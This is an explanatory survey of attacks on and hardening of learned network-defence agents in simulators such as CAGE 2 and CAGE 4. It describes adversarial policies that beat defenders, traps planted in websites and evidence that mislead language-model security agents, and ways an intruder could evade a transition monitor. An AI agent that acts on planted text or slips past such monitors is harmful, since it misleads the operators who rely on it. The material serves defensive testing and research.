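An attacker can also influence what an agent observes without editing the observations. In 2019, *Adversarial Policies* by Gleave and colleagues showed this with simulated robots that competed in pairs. The researchers kept one robot's policy fixed and used trial and error to train an opponent, which they called an adversarial policy, to beat it. Meijer writes that the opponent's movements looked random and uncoordinated, but it often won because its posture produced observations that led the other robot to fail.

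As a control, Gleave and colleagues also hid the adversarial opponent's position from the victim, which then did much better. This is strong evidence that the victim had been losing because of what it observed, since the opponent was no better at the game.

Wang and colleagues later found adversarial policies that beat a leading Go program without playing Go well. Meijer draws on their work to warn that good average performance does not imply good worst-case performance.

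### A learned attacker in CAGE 2

Meijer applied this idea to network defence, imagining a company that sells a trained defender with a fixed policy. An intruder does not know the policy's weights and cannot edit its observations or actions, but can practise against it using legal moves in the network.

Meijer first trained a PPO defender for 4 million steps against B_line and Meander. A third program imitated ordinary users, so the defender would not treat all activity as hostile. The penalty for Restore during training was 5 instead of 1, because an earlier version of the defender had used Restore almost half the time, even on machines where the intruder lacked root.

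The attacker, also trained with PPO, could not learn which actions were valid while a strong defender kept undoing its progress. Meijer therefore trained it for 600,000 steps against a defender that only monitored the network, until it could disrupt the operational server within 25 steps. Against the real defender, this attacker never left the first subnet, probably because it had not encountered decoys before.

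Meijer then trained the attacker for another 2 million steps against the real defender. In some versions, the attacker kept gaining root on the same machine and the defender kept restoring it. This lowered the defender's score, but the attacker did not reach the operational server, so Meijer raised its reward for Impact from 10 to 25. Smaller rewards for scanning and exploiting the server helped the attacker learn the route.

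The final test used 1,000 episodes of 100 steps against each attacker:

| Red agent | Defender's average score | Episodes with root on the operational server | Episodes without Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.0 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Meander | −27.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| B_line | −23.4 | 0.5% | 99.7% |
| Learned attacker | −119.3 | 99.7% | 59.4% |

The learned attacker gained root on the operational server in almost every episode but disrupted it in only about 41% of them. Meijer found that the defender often restored the server on the same step that the attacker tried to use Impact. When Meijer extended the episodes to 150 steps, the share of episodes without Impact fell to 49.4%, so some of the defender's apparent success came from the time limit.

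Sample episodes suggested that the attacker won by learning to exploit the defender's usual response. When the attacker gained root on a user machine, the defender usually restored that machine or set up a decoy on an enterprise server. Once the attacker had access to an enterprise server, it went back and escalated its access on a user machine again. The defender turned to the user machine, which gave the attacker another step to move towards the operational server. Every report the defender received could be accurate, because the attacker had returned to the user machine.

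The attacker also learned that it could attack the operational server from any enterprise server, so restoring one no longer cut off its route. The scripted red agents attack only from the enterprise server that revealed the operational server's address. The learned tactic does not depend on misleading the defender.

This result is the most direct evidence here that a network defender with good scores can fail against an opponent using only legal moves. However, it covers only one defender of average quality, whose contest score was close to that of the 12th-ranked entry. Meijer also found it hard to tell whether the attacker's odd moves were deceptive or just signs of incomplete training. About 7% of the attacker's actions were invalid.

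### Deception or an unfamiliar intruder?

A defender may fail against a new intruder that isn't trying to deceive it. Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Beyond CAGE* with six defenders they had entered in the CAGE 2 contest, including the one that finished second. All six used forms of PPO.

The researchers made a small change to Meander. The original does not return to a machine it has successfully exploited, even if the defender has since evicted it. The new version, RandomMeander, picks any known machine at random, including ones it already controls. It wastes many moves, and nobody trained it against the defenders. The table shows average scores over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps for three of the learned defenders and two simple baselines:

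| Defender | Against Meander | Against RandomMeander |
|---|---|---|
| Takes no action | −972.4 | −794.0 |
| Fixed rule that uses only Restore | −192.6 | −175.2 |
| Second-placed group of PPO policies | −19.5 | −26.8 |
| Single tuned PPO policy | −22.8 | −37.5 |
| Two-level PPO policy | −57.9 | −42.1 |

The two baselines did better against RandomMeander than against Meander, which confirms that RandomMeander is the less efficient attacker. Five of the six learned defenders did worse, by 11% to 65%, probably because RandomMeander tries to retake machines it has lost, which neither scripted attacker in training did. The sixth, the two-level policy, improved, but it had been the weakest of the six against Meander.

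Changing the network had a larger effect than changing the attacker. When Wolk and colleagues swapped the names and operating systems of two enterprise servers, the total losses of their two best defensive agents roughly tripled. Decoys depend on the operating system, so those the agents had learned to use on these servers no longer worked. An operator who saw only the increased losses might suspect an evasion attack.

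These results make Meijer's results harder to explain. The learned attacker returned to machines it had already compromised, much as RandomMeander does, so part of its success may have come from behaving in ways the defender had not seen. Training against this particular defender clearly mattered, since the earlier version could not leave the first subnet. But that training also taught the attacker to get past decoys, which does not necessarily involve deceiving the defender.

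In a simulator, a tester can separate the two explanations by stopping an episode just before a bad decision, saving the state, and removing only the suspected distraction from the observation. If the agent now protects the enterprise server, the distraction caused the mistake. If it still makes the wrong choice, it probably never learned to handle that stage of an intrusion. The tester can also run an attacker trained against a different defender. If that attacker does equally well, its success does not depend on a weakness specific to this agent's policy.

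The operator's next step depends on why the defender failed. If the intruder was unfamiliar, training the defender against more kinds of intruder may correct the problem. But an opponent that learns from the defender's reactions can look for a new weakness after each correction.

### Attack programs written by language models

*Trident* is more recent and tests learned attackers in the simulators CAGE 4 and CyberWheel. One language model summarises logs of earlier attacks, a second plans a strategy, and a third turns the plan into a Python program that controls the red agents for a whole episode. The researchers trained only the planner, a model with 7 billion parameters, and rewarded it for how well the program performed against a live defender. They also barred the models from reading the simulator's hidden information, such as which services were decoys.

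The attack worsened the scores of four CAGE 4 defenders by an average of 628% compared with the default red agent. At that rate, a defender that normally lost 100 points would lose 728. In CyberWheel, the attack removed more than 99% of the defender's reward. These percentages depend heavily on the starting score, so a nearly perfect defender can show a very large relative loss after a few bad steps.

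The researchers highlight two attacker behaviours, avoiding decoys and choosing which machines to attack based on their current state. Neither requires the attacker to mislead the defender, so the result is better evidence that the defenders trained against too narrow a range of intruders than that they are easy to deceive. *Trident* also reports that *SoK*, a review of reinforcement learning in cybersecurity by McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), identifies the use of a fixed attacker as one of the field's most common evaluation problems.

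### Planted evidence and language-model agents

Language-model agents read web pages, logs and source code, so an attacker can mislead them with ordinary text. *AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models with 11 web security puzzles. In each puzzle, an agent exploits a flaw in a website to find a secret string, called a flag. The models found 41% of the flags on unaltered sites.

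The researchers then added one trap at a time to puzzles that the models could usually solve. The 14 traps included links to a false administration page, fake flags and misleading file names. Each puzzle's flaw and correct solution stayed the same. The researchers tested three models on all 14 traps, and GPT-5 on the five that had most impaired the other models' performance.

Agents that still found the flag typically needed about 20 more turns and 2,000 more reasoning tokens. The effect on success varied much more. Gemma-4 31B kept nearly all of its successes, while GPT-OSS 120B lost roughly half to two thirds of its successes under the most damaging kinds of trap.

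Agents that followed a false lead did not always fail. DeepSeek-V4 Flash visited a decoy or touched planted bait in 57% of the runs with traps, and it solved 87% of those runs and 85% of the rest. GPT-OSS 120B solved 28% of runs when it took the bait and 65% when it didn't. It spent a median of about 14 steps on decoy pages, while the other two models spent about four. Being able to abandon a false lead seems to have mattered more than avoiding one.

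The comparison with a network defender is limited because these agents were attacking websites, not protecting them, and a CAGE 2 policy cannot read text. Golinelli and colleagues also did not add harmless text of similar length as a control, so some of the agents' extra effort may come from having more to read, although the researchers expect that effect to be small. *OpenSec* (2026) describes a test closer to defence, in which agents respond to incidents while attackers plant instructions in the evidence. Each source in the test is labelled as untrusted, corroborated or verified.

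Planted evidence exploits the same weakness in both kinds of agent. Golinelli and colleagues give the example of a forged log entry that marks an incident as resolved, which could lead an agent to close its investigation without any instruction to do so. Falsified observation bits for a compromised server could have the same effect on a CAGE 2 defender.

### Do attacks on raw values overstate the danger?

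Meijer thinks that letting an attacker directly change a defender's observations assumes too powerful an attacker, because operators can protect logs and traffic data. Molina-Markham and colleagues gave the same reason.

The objection is right about attacks that can alter every reading. For example, an intruder with root on the host alone could not carry out the shift of 0.18 in the worked example. Counting impossible bit patterns also overstates the danger, since 58% of the 4,096 combinations in the earlier CAGE example break the observation's format.

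But limiting the size of each change can make a test too lenient. Suppose a tester correctly assumes that the intruder controls $b$ and $c$, and applies the gradient-sign method with the same limit of 0.18. The preference falls only to 0.138, so the agent passes. A real intruder with root on both sources can ignore that limit and set both readings to 0, which changes the decision. An intruder editing a log only has to keep the entries believable.

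Protecting every log does not remove the danger either. Meijer's attacker never changed a stored value, yet it reached the operational server in almost every episode. The agent can use cryptography to confirm that a report is genuine, but not to detect that the intruder caused the reported event as a distraction.

Adversarial policies also assume that the attacker can practise extensively against the target. Meijer's attacker trained for 2 million steps, or about 20,000 episodes of 100 steps. Nobody could do that unnoticed on a live network, so a real attacker would need a copy of the defender or a close substitute. The attacker might get one by buying the product. If the operator trained a private policy, the attack would have to transfer from another defender. Meijer left it to future work to test whether this attacker could beat even the contest's winning entries.

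## Training for robustness and testing the result

Developers can harden a policy by exposing it to false observations and capable opponents during training. They can also add a monitor that takes over when the agent's inputs look unfamiliar. Most of these methods reduce performance somewhat under ordinary conditions, and a hardened agent may still fail against attacks unlike those it trained on.

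### Training on false observations

The simplest method is to attack the agent while it learns. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes two early versions from 2017. Pattanaik and colleagues altered observations to make the agent more likely to choose its worst action, then trained it on them. Behzadan and Munir periodically added altered observations to DQN's memory, choosing those that produced the largest prediction errors.

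In the Atari game Pong, Behzadan and Munir's training raised the score under attack only from −21, the lowest possible, to −5, out of a maximum of 21. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) report this figure in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They also found that simple adversarial training often made learning unstable or gave little protection against strong attacks.

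Generating the attacks also takes computing time. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) presents Advis, a method meant to reduce this time by estimating worst-case performance from episodes the agent has already played in standard training. Advis achieved the highest worst-case returns in the benchmarks tested.

### A worst-case objective

Zhang and colleagues put the problem on a firmer footing with the state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step, an attacker $\nu$ replaces the true state $s$ with a false one from a permitted set $B(s)$. The agent acts on the false state, but the environment continues from the true one. The aim is the policy with the best return against its worst attacker:

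$$\max_\pi\ \min_\nu\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s_t)),\quad \nu(s_t)\in B(s_t)$$

For a CAGE 2 defender, the set would contain valid observations instead of full states. If an intruder controls the reports from three machines, the set has 1,728 members.

For a fixed policy, the worst-case value $\tilde V$ satisfies

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid\tilde s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\bigr]$$

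The attacker chooses the false state $\tilde s$ that leads to the lowest value, taking future attacks into account. Applying the formula repeatedly converges to the worst case, so a tester could calculate it exactly for a small system.

Finding the best policy under attack is harder. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which an attacker disguises each state as another. The policy that is best without an attack then earns nothing, while one that acts at random still earns some reward. They also prove that there may be no policy that is best from every state, because improving the outcome from one state can worsen it from another.

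### Penalising changes of mind

Their practical method penalises a policy if small changes to its input alter its choice. They measure the change with the total variation distance $D_{TV}$, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of action probabilities. It is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if no action has a positive probability in both. If an agent chooses Restore with a probability of 0.96 on a true observation and 0.10 on a false one, the distance is at least 0.86.

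The loss of return under attack is at most

$$2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}\ \max_{s}\max_{\tilde s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)\bigr)$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward or penalty. For PPO, the researchers penalise a related measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is easier to compute. In ten Atari and control environments, the method made agents much more robust to strong white-box attacks. In some of them, the agents also did better without an attack.

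The bound supports using the penalty but is too loose to be a guarantee here. With $\gamma=0.99$ and penalties of up to 10, it multiplies the distance by about 198,000, although the discounted return can never differ by more than 1,000. The bound is therefore useful to a tester only if the distance is below about 0.005.

An agent can also avoid the penalty by choosing Monitor whatever it observes, because its action never changes, but it then never stops an intruder. Developers therefore have to check performance both with and without attacks when setting the penalty's strength.

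Every method that relies only on the current observation has a more basic limit. If an intruder can make a compromised server look exactly like a healthy one, no training can teach the agent to tell them apart. The agent can treat servers that look healthy as suspect, but constant resets disrupt service. To distinguish the servers, it needs more information, such as a sensor the intruder does not control or a memory of what it observed before the intruder gained root.

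### What worst-case training costs

Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, compared standard training with worst-case training on four simulated robots. The table gives average returns without an attack and under the most damaging of the attacks they tried:

| Task | Standard, no attack | Hardened, no attack | Standard, worst attack | Hardened, worst attack |
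|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 |

Hardening reduced the normal return by between 32% and 72%. On these figures, the hardened HalfCheetah agent has the higher average return only if more than about 74% of episodes involve the worst attack. For Ant, the threshold is about 44%. When attacks are rarer than this, an operator may still prefer the hardened agent if a single successful attack would be disastrous.

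Li and colleagues argue that much of this loss in performance is avoidable. If false observations never change which action is correct, the policy that performs best without an attacker is also the most robust. They say that training against the strongest attackers gets stuck in mediocre policies, so their method, BARPO, adjusts the attacker's strength as the agent learns. It consistently did better than ordinary worst-case training. However, their argument does not apply to an intruder who hides a compromise, because the false observation then calls for a different action than the true one would.

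*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, for methods that guard against changes in how the environment behaves, the set of permitted changes strongly affects how cautious the policies become and how realistic the worst case is. For example, a team that trains a CAGE 2 agent against false reports from all 13 machines is likely to get one that distrusts every report, even though few intruders would control that many machines.

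### Certified bounds

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee of an agent's minimum performance under a defined set of changes. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work that applied certified defences for classifiers to DQN by treating each action as a label.

A tester can certify single decisions by brute force for a policy as small as the CAGE 2 winner's. Running a network of 6,372 weights on all 1,728 versions of an observation takes about 11 million multiplications, which a modern computer can do easily. The test either confirms that the preferred action is the same for every version or identifies the false reports that change it.

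This certifies only one decision. Each false report can lead to a different next state, so the number of possible attacks grows exponentially over an episode. An unchanged action may also be a bad one, as with the agent that always chooses Monitor. The certificate covers only the changes in the set, so it no longer applies once the intruder controls a fourth machine.

### Training against red agents that learn

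Hardening against false readings does not prepare an agent for an opponent like Meijer's, which beat the defender with legal moves. For that, developers can train the defender against red agents that learn too. If the two simply take turns improving, the defender may forget how to beat earlier opponents. The double-oracle method described in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) avoids this by keeping every policy:

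1. Start with a few red and blue policies and calculate the mixture of each side's policies from which neither side would gain by switching to another policy it already has.
2. Train a new red policy against the blue mixture, and a new blue policy against the red mixture.
3. Add any policy that improves on the existing ones, and repeat.

With exact best responses, the process converges to an equilibrium of the whole game. Deep reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses, so convergence is no longer guaranteed. *CyGym* (2025) points out a further difficulty when an action can target any subset of devices. With 13 machines, there are 8,192 subsets for each type of action. Its method uses estimated action values to search the possible actions instead of considering every combination.

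Britain's ARCD programme has tried a related approach. *AI vs. AI*, a Frazer-Nash poster by Miles, describes a BAE Systems method that builds a weighted ensemble of blue agents over several generations. It measures exploitability, the extra payoff a red agent gets by switching from its current tactics to the most effective ones it can find against the defender. In CAGE 2, with red agents trained by PPO, exploitability fell from 39.52 to −12.50. In PrimAITE, with red agents produced by a genetic algorithm, it fell from 0.01938 to 0.0036.

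The value of −12.50 means that the newly trained red agent did worse than the existing ones. A perfect search would never give a negative value, because the red agent could always keep its current tactics. The defender may have become very hard to beat, or PPO may have failed to find a weakness that a longer search would reveal. The poster gives no scores for ordinary play, so it is unclear how much performance, if any, the defender loses there.

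McFadden and colleagues measured the effect of varied opponents in MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2. The table shows the average score of defenders trained against one scripted attacker or both:

| Trained against | Tested on B_line | Tested on Meander | Tested on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| B_line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

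The defender trained against both attackers scored better than each specialist, which had trained against only one, when facing the attacker that specialist had not met. But it scored about 21 points worse than the B_line specialist against B_line, and 18 points worse than the Meander specialist against Meander. On the mixed test, it scored only 1.2 points better than the B_line specialist, well within the margin of error.

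Training on varied networks may also help. Miles reports that developers in another ARCD project used GPT-4 to create 80 network configurations with an average of 24 computers each. Blue agents trained on more of these networks did better on networks they had never seen.

### Handing over when inputs look unfamiliar

A monitor can also detect situations the agent did not encounter in training. It examines the computer network's behaviour, whereas the backdoor detectors described earlier examine the agent's neurons or action probabilities. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos, 2024) describes one built for a CAGE 2 defender that chooses between learned policies using a decision structure called a behaviour tree.

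The researchers ran the defender for 10,000 episodes of 100 steps against each scripted attacker and recorded every transition, meaning an observation, the action that followed and the next observation. During deployment, the monitor raises an alarm if the latest transition's probability in this record is at or below a threshold $\rho$. With $\rho=0$, it flags only transitions that never occurred in the record.

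They then counted how many of 1,000 new episodes against the same attackers contained at least one alarm:

| Threshold $\rho$ | Meander | B_line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 782 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The monitor is usable only at the lowest setting. If a transition's probability is its share of all one million recorded transitions, as the paper's definition suggests, a threshold of 0.00001 rejects any transition that occurred ten times or fewer, and almost every episode contains at least one that rare.

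In another test, the red agent began as Meander and switched to B_line at a random step. The monitor raised an alarm on the next step. The system then used Restore to return the affected machine to a safe state and switched to the policy trained against B_line. With this response, episodes had at most two unfamiliar transitions. Without Restore, the network kept moving into unfamiliar states even after the system switched policies.

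When Samaddar and colleagues removed the B_line policy and records, the monitor still detected the change, but the number of unfamiliar transitions per episode rose sharply. Detecting a new attacker did not give the agent a way to defeat it. The researchers want human experts to handle such cases, though their experiments used Restore as the automatic response.

The researchers did not test the monitor against false observations, and an intruder could probably evade it by choosing familiar ones. For example, a healthy server that still looks healthy after the agent does nothing is one of the most common transitions. An intruder could also set off alarms on purpose to trigger needless resets. The researchers ran all the tests in a simulator and warn that a real testbed may behave differently.

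### How often published tests fall short

The review by McFadden and colleagues shows how much can go wrong before anyone attacks the agent. They examined 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for security, published between 2018 and 2025, and looked for 11 pitfalls. Two reviewers assessed each paper. Every paper had at least two of the pitfalls, and the average was 5.8. These counts include partial cases:

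| Pitfall | Papers |
|---|---|
| No full evidence that training had settled on a stable policy | 47 |
| Missing training settings | 45 |
| Too little analysis of variation between training runs | 44 |
| Hidden information treated as visible | 40 |
| Unclear definition of the states, actions, rewards or transitions | 39 |
| No allowance for changing attackers or networks | 36 |
| Gains not separated from advantages built into the environment | 33 |
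| Weak case for using reinforcement learning at all | 29 |
| Oversimplified environment | 27 |
| Task modelled incorrectly | 23 |
| Assumptions that cannot hold in practice | 19 |

Only seven of the papers concern autonomous cyber defence, so the counts describe the wider field. The review also left out systems with several learning agents.

### Measuring clean performance

The first step in testing a hardened agent is to define the threat model. A team that defines it after seeing the results can too easily exclude the attacks that worked.

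Next, the team measures performance without an attack, which gives the baseline for judging the damage from attacks and any performance lost to hardening. One training run is not enough, because scores can vary widely between runs. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) retrained KEEP, one of two CAGE 4 defenders with public code and weights, from three random seeds. The average scores ranged from about −317 to −190, while the released version averaged −191. A team that compared one hardened agent with one ordinary agent could easily mistake this kind of variation for the effect of hardening.

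Test scores vary too, even for a single trained policy. The CAGE 4 evaluation script fixes the random events in the network but not the policy's random choices. KEEP's own choices accounted for about 89% of the variation between episodes. An average over 100 episodes had a standard error of about 6.3 points, and two identical policies differed by up to 14.9 points. First and second place on the leaderboard are 4.65 points apart. By these figures, measuring the difference between two agents to within 5 points would take about 1,200 episodes per agent.

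McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five training runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. Teams should report the average result and the spread, including how the agent performs in its worst episodes.

Evaluations should also break down the score. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which collects advice from a workshop of 25 experts, recommends measuring which machines the intruder attacks, how often, and where the defender acts, because a high reward shows only that the agent is good at earning reward. For example, CAGE 4 deducts one point for every Restore, a penalty missing from the contest's published reward tables. Rice and colleagues found that this penalty made up 41% of KEEP's losses. It also accounted for about 40 of the 51 points between KEEP and the better-scoring H-MARL, so most of that gap does not reflect damage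 by the intruder.

### Attacking the hardened agent

A weak attack can make a fragile agent look safe. Li and colleagues attacked the standard and hardened HalfCheetah agents in several ways, with the same limit on the size of each change:

| Attack on observations | Standard agent | Hardened agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,048 | 1,412 |
| Random changes | 4,463 | 1,363 |
| Changes guided by a value network | 3,281 | 1,359 |
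| Changes that most alter the agent's action | 918 | 1,402 |
| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | −213 | 1,079 |

The standard agent lost 12% of its return under random changes and all of it under the learned attacker, so a tester who tried only random changes would underestimate the agent's vulnerability. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) also uses learned attackers for training, alternating between improving the attacker and improving the agent.

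The attacker in a test should also know about the defence. If the team has added the transition monitor, the tester should look for harmful false reports that produce only familiar transitions. If the defender trained against a red agent, the tester should train a new red agent against the finished defender and record the number of training steps, because a failed attack after 10,000 steps is much weaker evidence of robustness than one after 10 million.

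The tester should allow only changes that the threat model permits at each stage of the intrusion. The tester should then replay the most damaging cases as real traffic or edited logs to confirm that an intruder could produce them.

Tests should also include attacks that use legal moves. Rice and colleagues hand-coded a more aggressive version of the CAGE 4 red agent rather than training one. It gained root access faster, returned more often to machines it already controlled and spent more time disrupting services. Against this agent, KEEP's average score fell from −187 to −1,116, and H-MARL's fell from −136 to −843.

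### What 300 clean episodes prove

Suppose a hardened agent survives 300 independent test episodes without a serious failure. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.01$$

The tester can be 95% confident that the agent fails in no more than about 1% of episodes. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 episodes without a failure.

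This bound covers only attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. If the tester picks each episode's attack at random from 10,000 possibilities, and ten of them always defeat the agent while the rest never do, the failure rate is 0.1%. The agent then has a 74% chance of passing all 300 episodes, but an intruder who finds one of the ten will succeed every time they use it.

If the 300 episodes consist of 100 for each of three attacks, the bound for any one attack is looser, at about 3%. The result also applies only to the agent that was tested, so an agent retrained with a new seed must be tested again.

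The episodes have to be independent as well. Their 30,000 steps don't count as separate tests, because one mistake affects the steps that follow. Rice and colleagues also found that KEEP's evaluation script runs at most 12 distinct episodes when it uses 12 parallel workers. If 300 results came from 12 distinct episodes, the bound would be about 22% instead of 1%.

### Comparing with a simple rule

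A learned defender should outperform a simple rule, such as restoring any machine that appears compromised. Otherwise, the operator can use the rule, which is easier to inspect. McFadden and colleagues also recommend testing an agent that acts at random, since some environments make almost any behaviour look good. In one of their malware experiments, random actions achieved a large part of the trained agent's performance.

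The comparison is fair only if both defenders use the simulator in the same way. In CAGE 4, Restore takes five steps, and the simulator silently discards any new command sent to an agent that is still busy. It deducts a point for a Restore even when it discards the command. KEEP checks whether its agents are busy, which the standard observation does not show.

Rice and colleagues tested a simple rule that was right 65% of the time when it chose a machine to restore, compared with 46% for KEEP. When the rule sent commands without checking whether the agents were free, it scored 333 points worse than KEEP, almost entirely because of the extra penalties. When it waited until the agents were free, the researchers found no clear difference between the two. A team that ran only the first comparison would have wrongly concluded that learning was far better than the rule.

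### Faults and shortcuts in the simulator

Errors in the simulator can undermine every earlier step. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *CybORG++*, released a corrected version of CAGE 2 after finding several:

- Some actions did not work as intended. The simulator confused one type of decoy with another, and the defender could not remove a third type.
- Only some kinds of exploit reliably led to the penalty for a compromised machine.
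- On certain machines, the defender's observations often missed an exploit.

An agent trained on the faulty version may have learned to rely on these errors, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

The same researchers built MiniCAGE, which runs up to about 1,000 times faster than CAGE 2 when it simulates many networks in parallel. To check that the two simulators match, they compared three simple defenders against two attackers for 500 episodes each, and the average scores agreed closely. They did not test a learned defender, though, and learning agents are good at finding differences that simple rules never encounter.

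Even when CybORG works as designed, it makes the defender's job too easy. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024) explains that by default the blue agent observes all of the red agent's actions. The missed exploits that Emerson and colleagues found were faults in this design, not a deliberate model of imperfect sensors. Oesch and colleagues added adjustable detection rates and set them to what they considered realistic values, such as 50% for a new user account, 15% for a new process and 5% for a new session. The rates affected how well the agent performed. If an intruder opens ten sessions, a 5% detection rate gives about a 60% chance that the defender notices none of them.

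The workshop experts use the term "magic" observations for information that no real monitoring tool could supply. Hicks and colleagues recommend building observations from the logs and alerts a real defender would have, and adding realistic users so that the agent also encounters harmless anomalies.

They also advise against having agents take turns, because real attackers and defenders act at the same time. McFadden and colleagues measured how much the order matters in MiniCAGE. A defender trained to move before the red agent scored −17.2 when it moved first and −72.7 when it moved second. One trained to move second scored −15.8 when it did so and −21.0 when it moved first. Testers can run the same comparison in a few hours, and a large drop shows that the agent depends on the simulator's turn order.

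### Repeating the test on an emulated network

The last step is to repeat the most important tests on an emulated network, where real software runs on virtual machines. This can reveal delays, failed commands and missing log entries that the simulator did not model. Hicks and colleagues advise comparing observations, actions and rewards in the simulator and the emulator before trusting the simulator. They add that moving ARCD's agent from PrimAITE to PalisAIDE took considerable engineering.

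The ARCD programme has also developed CAESAR, a simulator and emulator designed together. Its blue agents act through a commercial security product, and its red agents use Cobalt Strike, a tool that professional testers use to imitate intruders. Miles reports a first successful transfer from simulation to emulation, and says this approach makes training more than 1,000 times faster than on a real system.

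That difference in speed limits how much a team can test. If an agent acts every 30 seconds, as in the KTH water plant, 300 episodes of 100 steps take more than ten days on one emulated network. Running fewer episodes leaves more uncertainty. Even if an agent never failed in the 20 episodes that Le and Stadler ran against each attacker, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%. Teams therefore need to run several copies of the network in parallel or save emulation for the attacks that did the most damage in simulation.

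## How one compromise can reach agents across a network, and how to contain it

A large network may need many defensive agents, and an attacker who compromises one may be able to use it, or what they learn from it, against the others. Testing a single agent therefore misses part of the risk. The damage the attacker can do depends on which part of the agent they control.

### What an attacker gains from a takeover

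"Takeover" can mean steering an agent's choices, replacing its policy, or controlling the machine it runs on.

An attacker can steer an agent by feeding it false observations or a backdoor's trigger, without changing its software. The agent may then ignore an intrusion, reset a healthy server or block legitimate traffic. The attacker can cause only the responses they can elicit from the existing policy, and usually only while the misleading observation lasts.

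An attacker who replaces the policy no longer has to mislead it. The new policy can fail to respond to any intrusion, or restore a healthy server on every step, and it will keep doing so after the attacker has left the network. However, the program that runs the policy still limits it to the same actions. A replacement policy in CAGE 2 could misuse the 145 actions but could not add another, such as copying files from a server.

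An attacker with root on the agent's machine escapes that limit too, because they can send their own commands with the agent's credentials. They can also read the agent's map of the network, sign messages with its keys and send operators false reports. They don't need to attack the learned policy, since an ordinary software flaw may be enough to get in.

| What the attacker controls | Blocking traffic and resetting hosts | Ignoring an intrusion | How operators regain control |
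|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent observes | Only where a false reading or trigger causes it | Only where a false reading or trigger causes it | Restore true readings; replace the policy if it has a backdoor |
| The policy | Any action the agent's program allows | Any intrusion the attacker chooses | Reinstall verified weights |
| The machine | Any command the agent's credentials allow | The attacker can also delete alerts and forge reports | Rebuild the machine and replace its keys and passwords |

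An agent that blocks traffic causes an outage that people notice, but an agent that ignores an intruder may cause no visible event. Operators therefore need alerts from a source the agent does not control.

The attacks described so far on network defenders trained by reinforcement learning took place in simulators or on emulated networks. The lack of a takeover on a live network offers little reassurance, because none of the projects described earlier has reported putting such an agent in charge of a live network. Incidents with other privileged software can serve only as analogies.

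### How harm spreads

*Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019), by a NATO research group, examines many of these problems. It describes software that defends the computers on a military vehicle, ship or drone. An enemy may jam the vehicle's radio, so the agent has to plan and act without outside help. The report sets out functions and requirements rather than a finished product, and reinforcement learning is only one of the methods it considers.

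The group describes two ways to organise several agents. In a centralised system, a master agent evaluates the data and commands the others, so an attacker who controls the master controls the whole system. In a distributed system, the agents negotiate as equals, and an agent that loses contact with the others can still protect its own part of the system. The distributed design removes the single point of failure but makes coordination more complex, and each agent must decide which peers to trust.

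Harm can spread even if the agents never communicate. If 50 hosts run the same policy, a trigger or false log entry that works on one will work on the others wherever the attacker can produce the same observation. The attacker can also steal one copy and test attacks on it offline.

A shared update channel can carry a bad policy to every agent at once. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The fault was accidental and did not involve a defender trained by reinforcement learning, but an attacker who controlled such a channel would have the same reach.

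Cooperating agents act on each other's messages, so they can also spread harm through false ones. In one of the NATO group's examples, infected maintenance equipment plants malware in a vehicle's management system. That system's agent detects a suspicious scan and alerts the agents on other systems. The agent on the communications system then refuses configuration changes, which stops the malware from hijacking a radio channel. Eventually the agents isolate their systems and start recovery.

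A compromised agent could send the same alerts when there was no malware. If the other agents trusted it, they would isolate healthy systems and might immobilise the vehicle, so the attacker could direct all of them by compromising only one.

The same problem could arise between organisations. Britain's planned Cyber Shield will need agents that run national operations under the control of individual organisations and communicate securely with one another, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. These agents are unlikely to be small policies trained by reinforcement learning, but a false warning from a trusted member could still cause needless blocking at other organisations.

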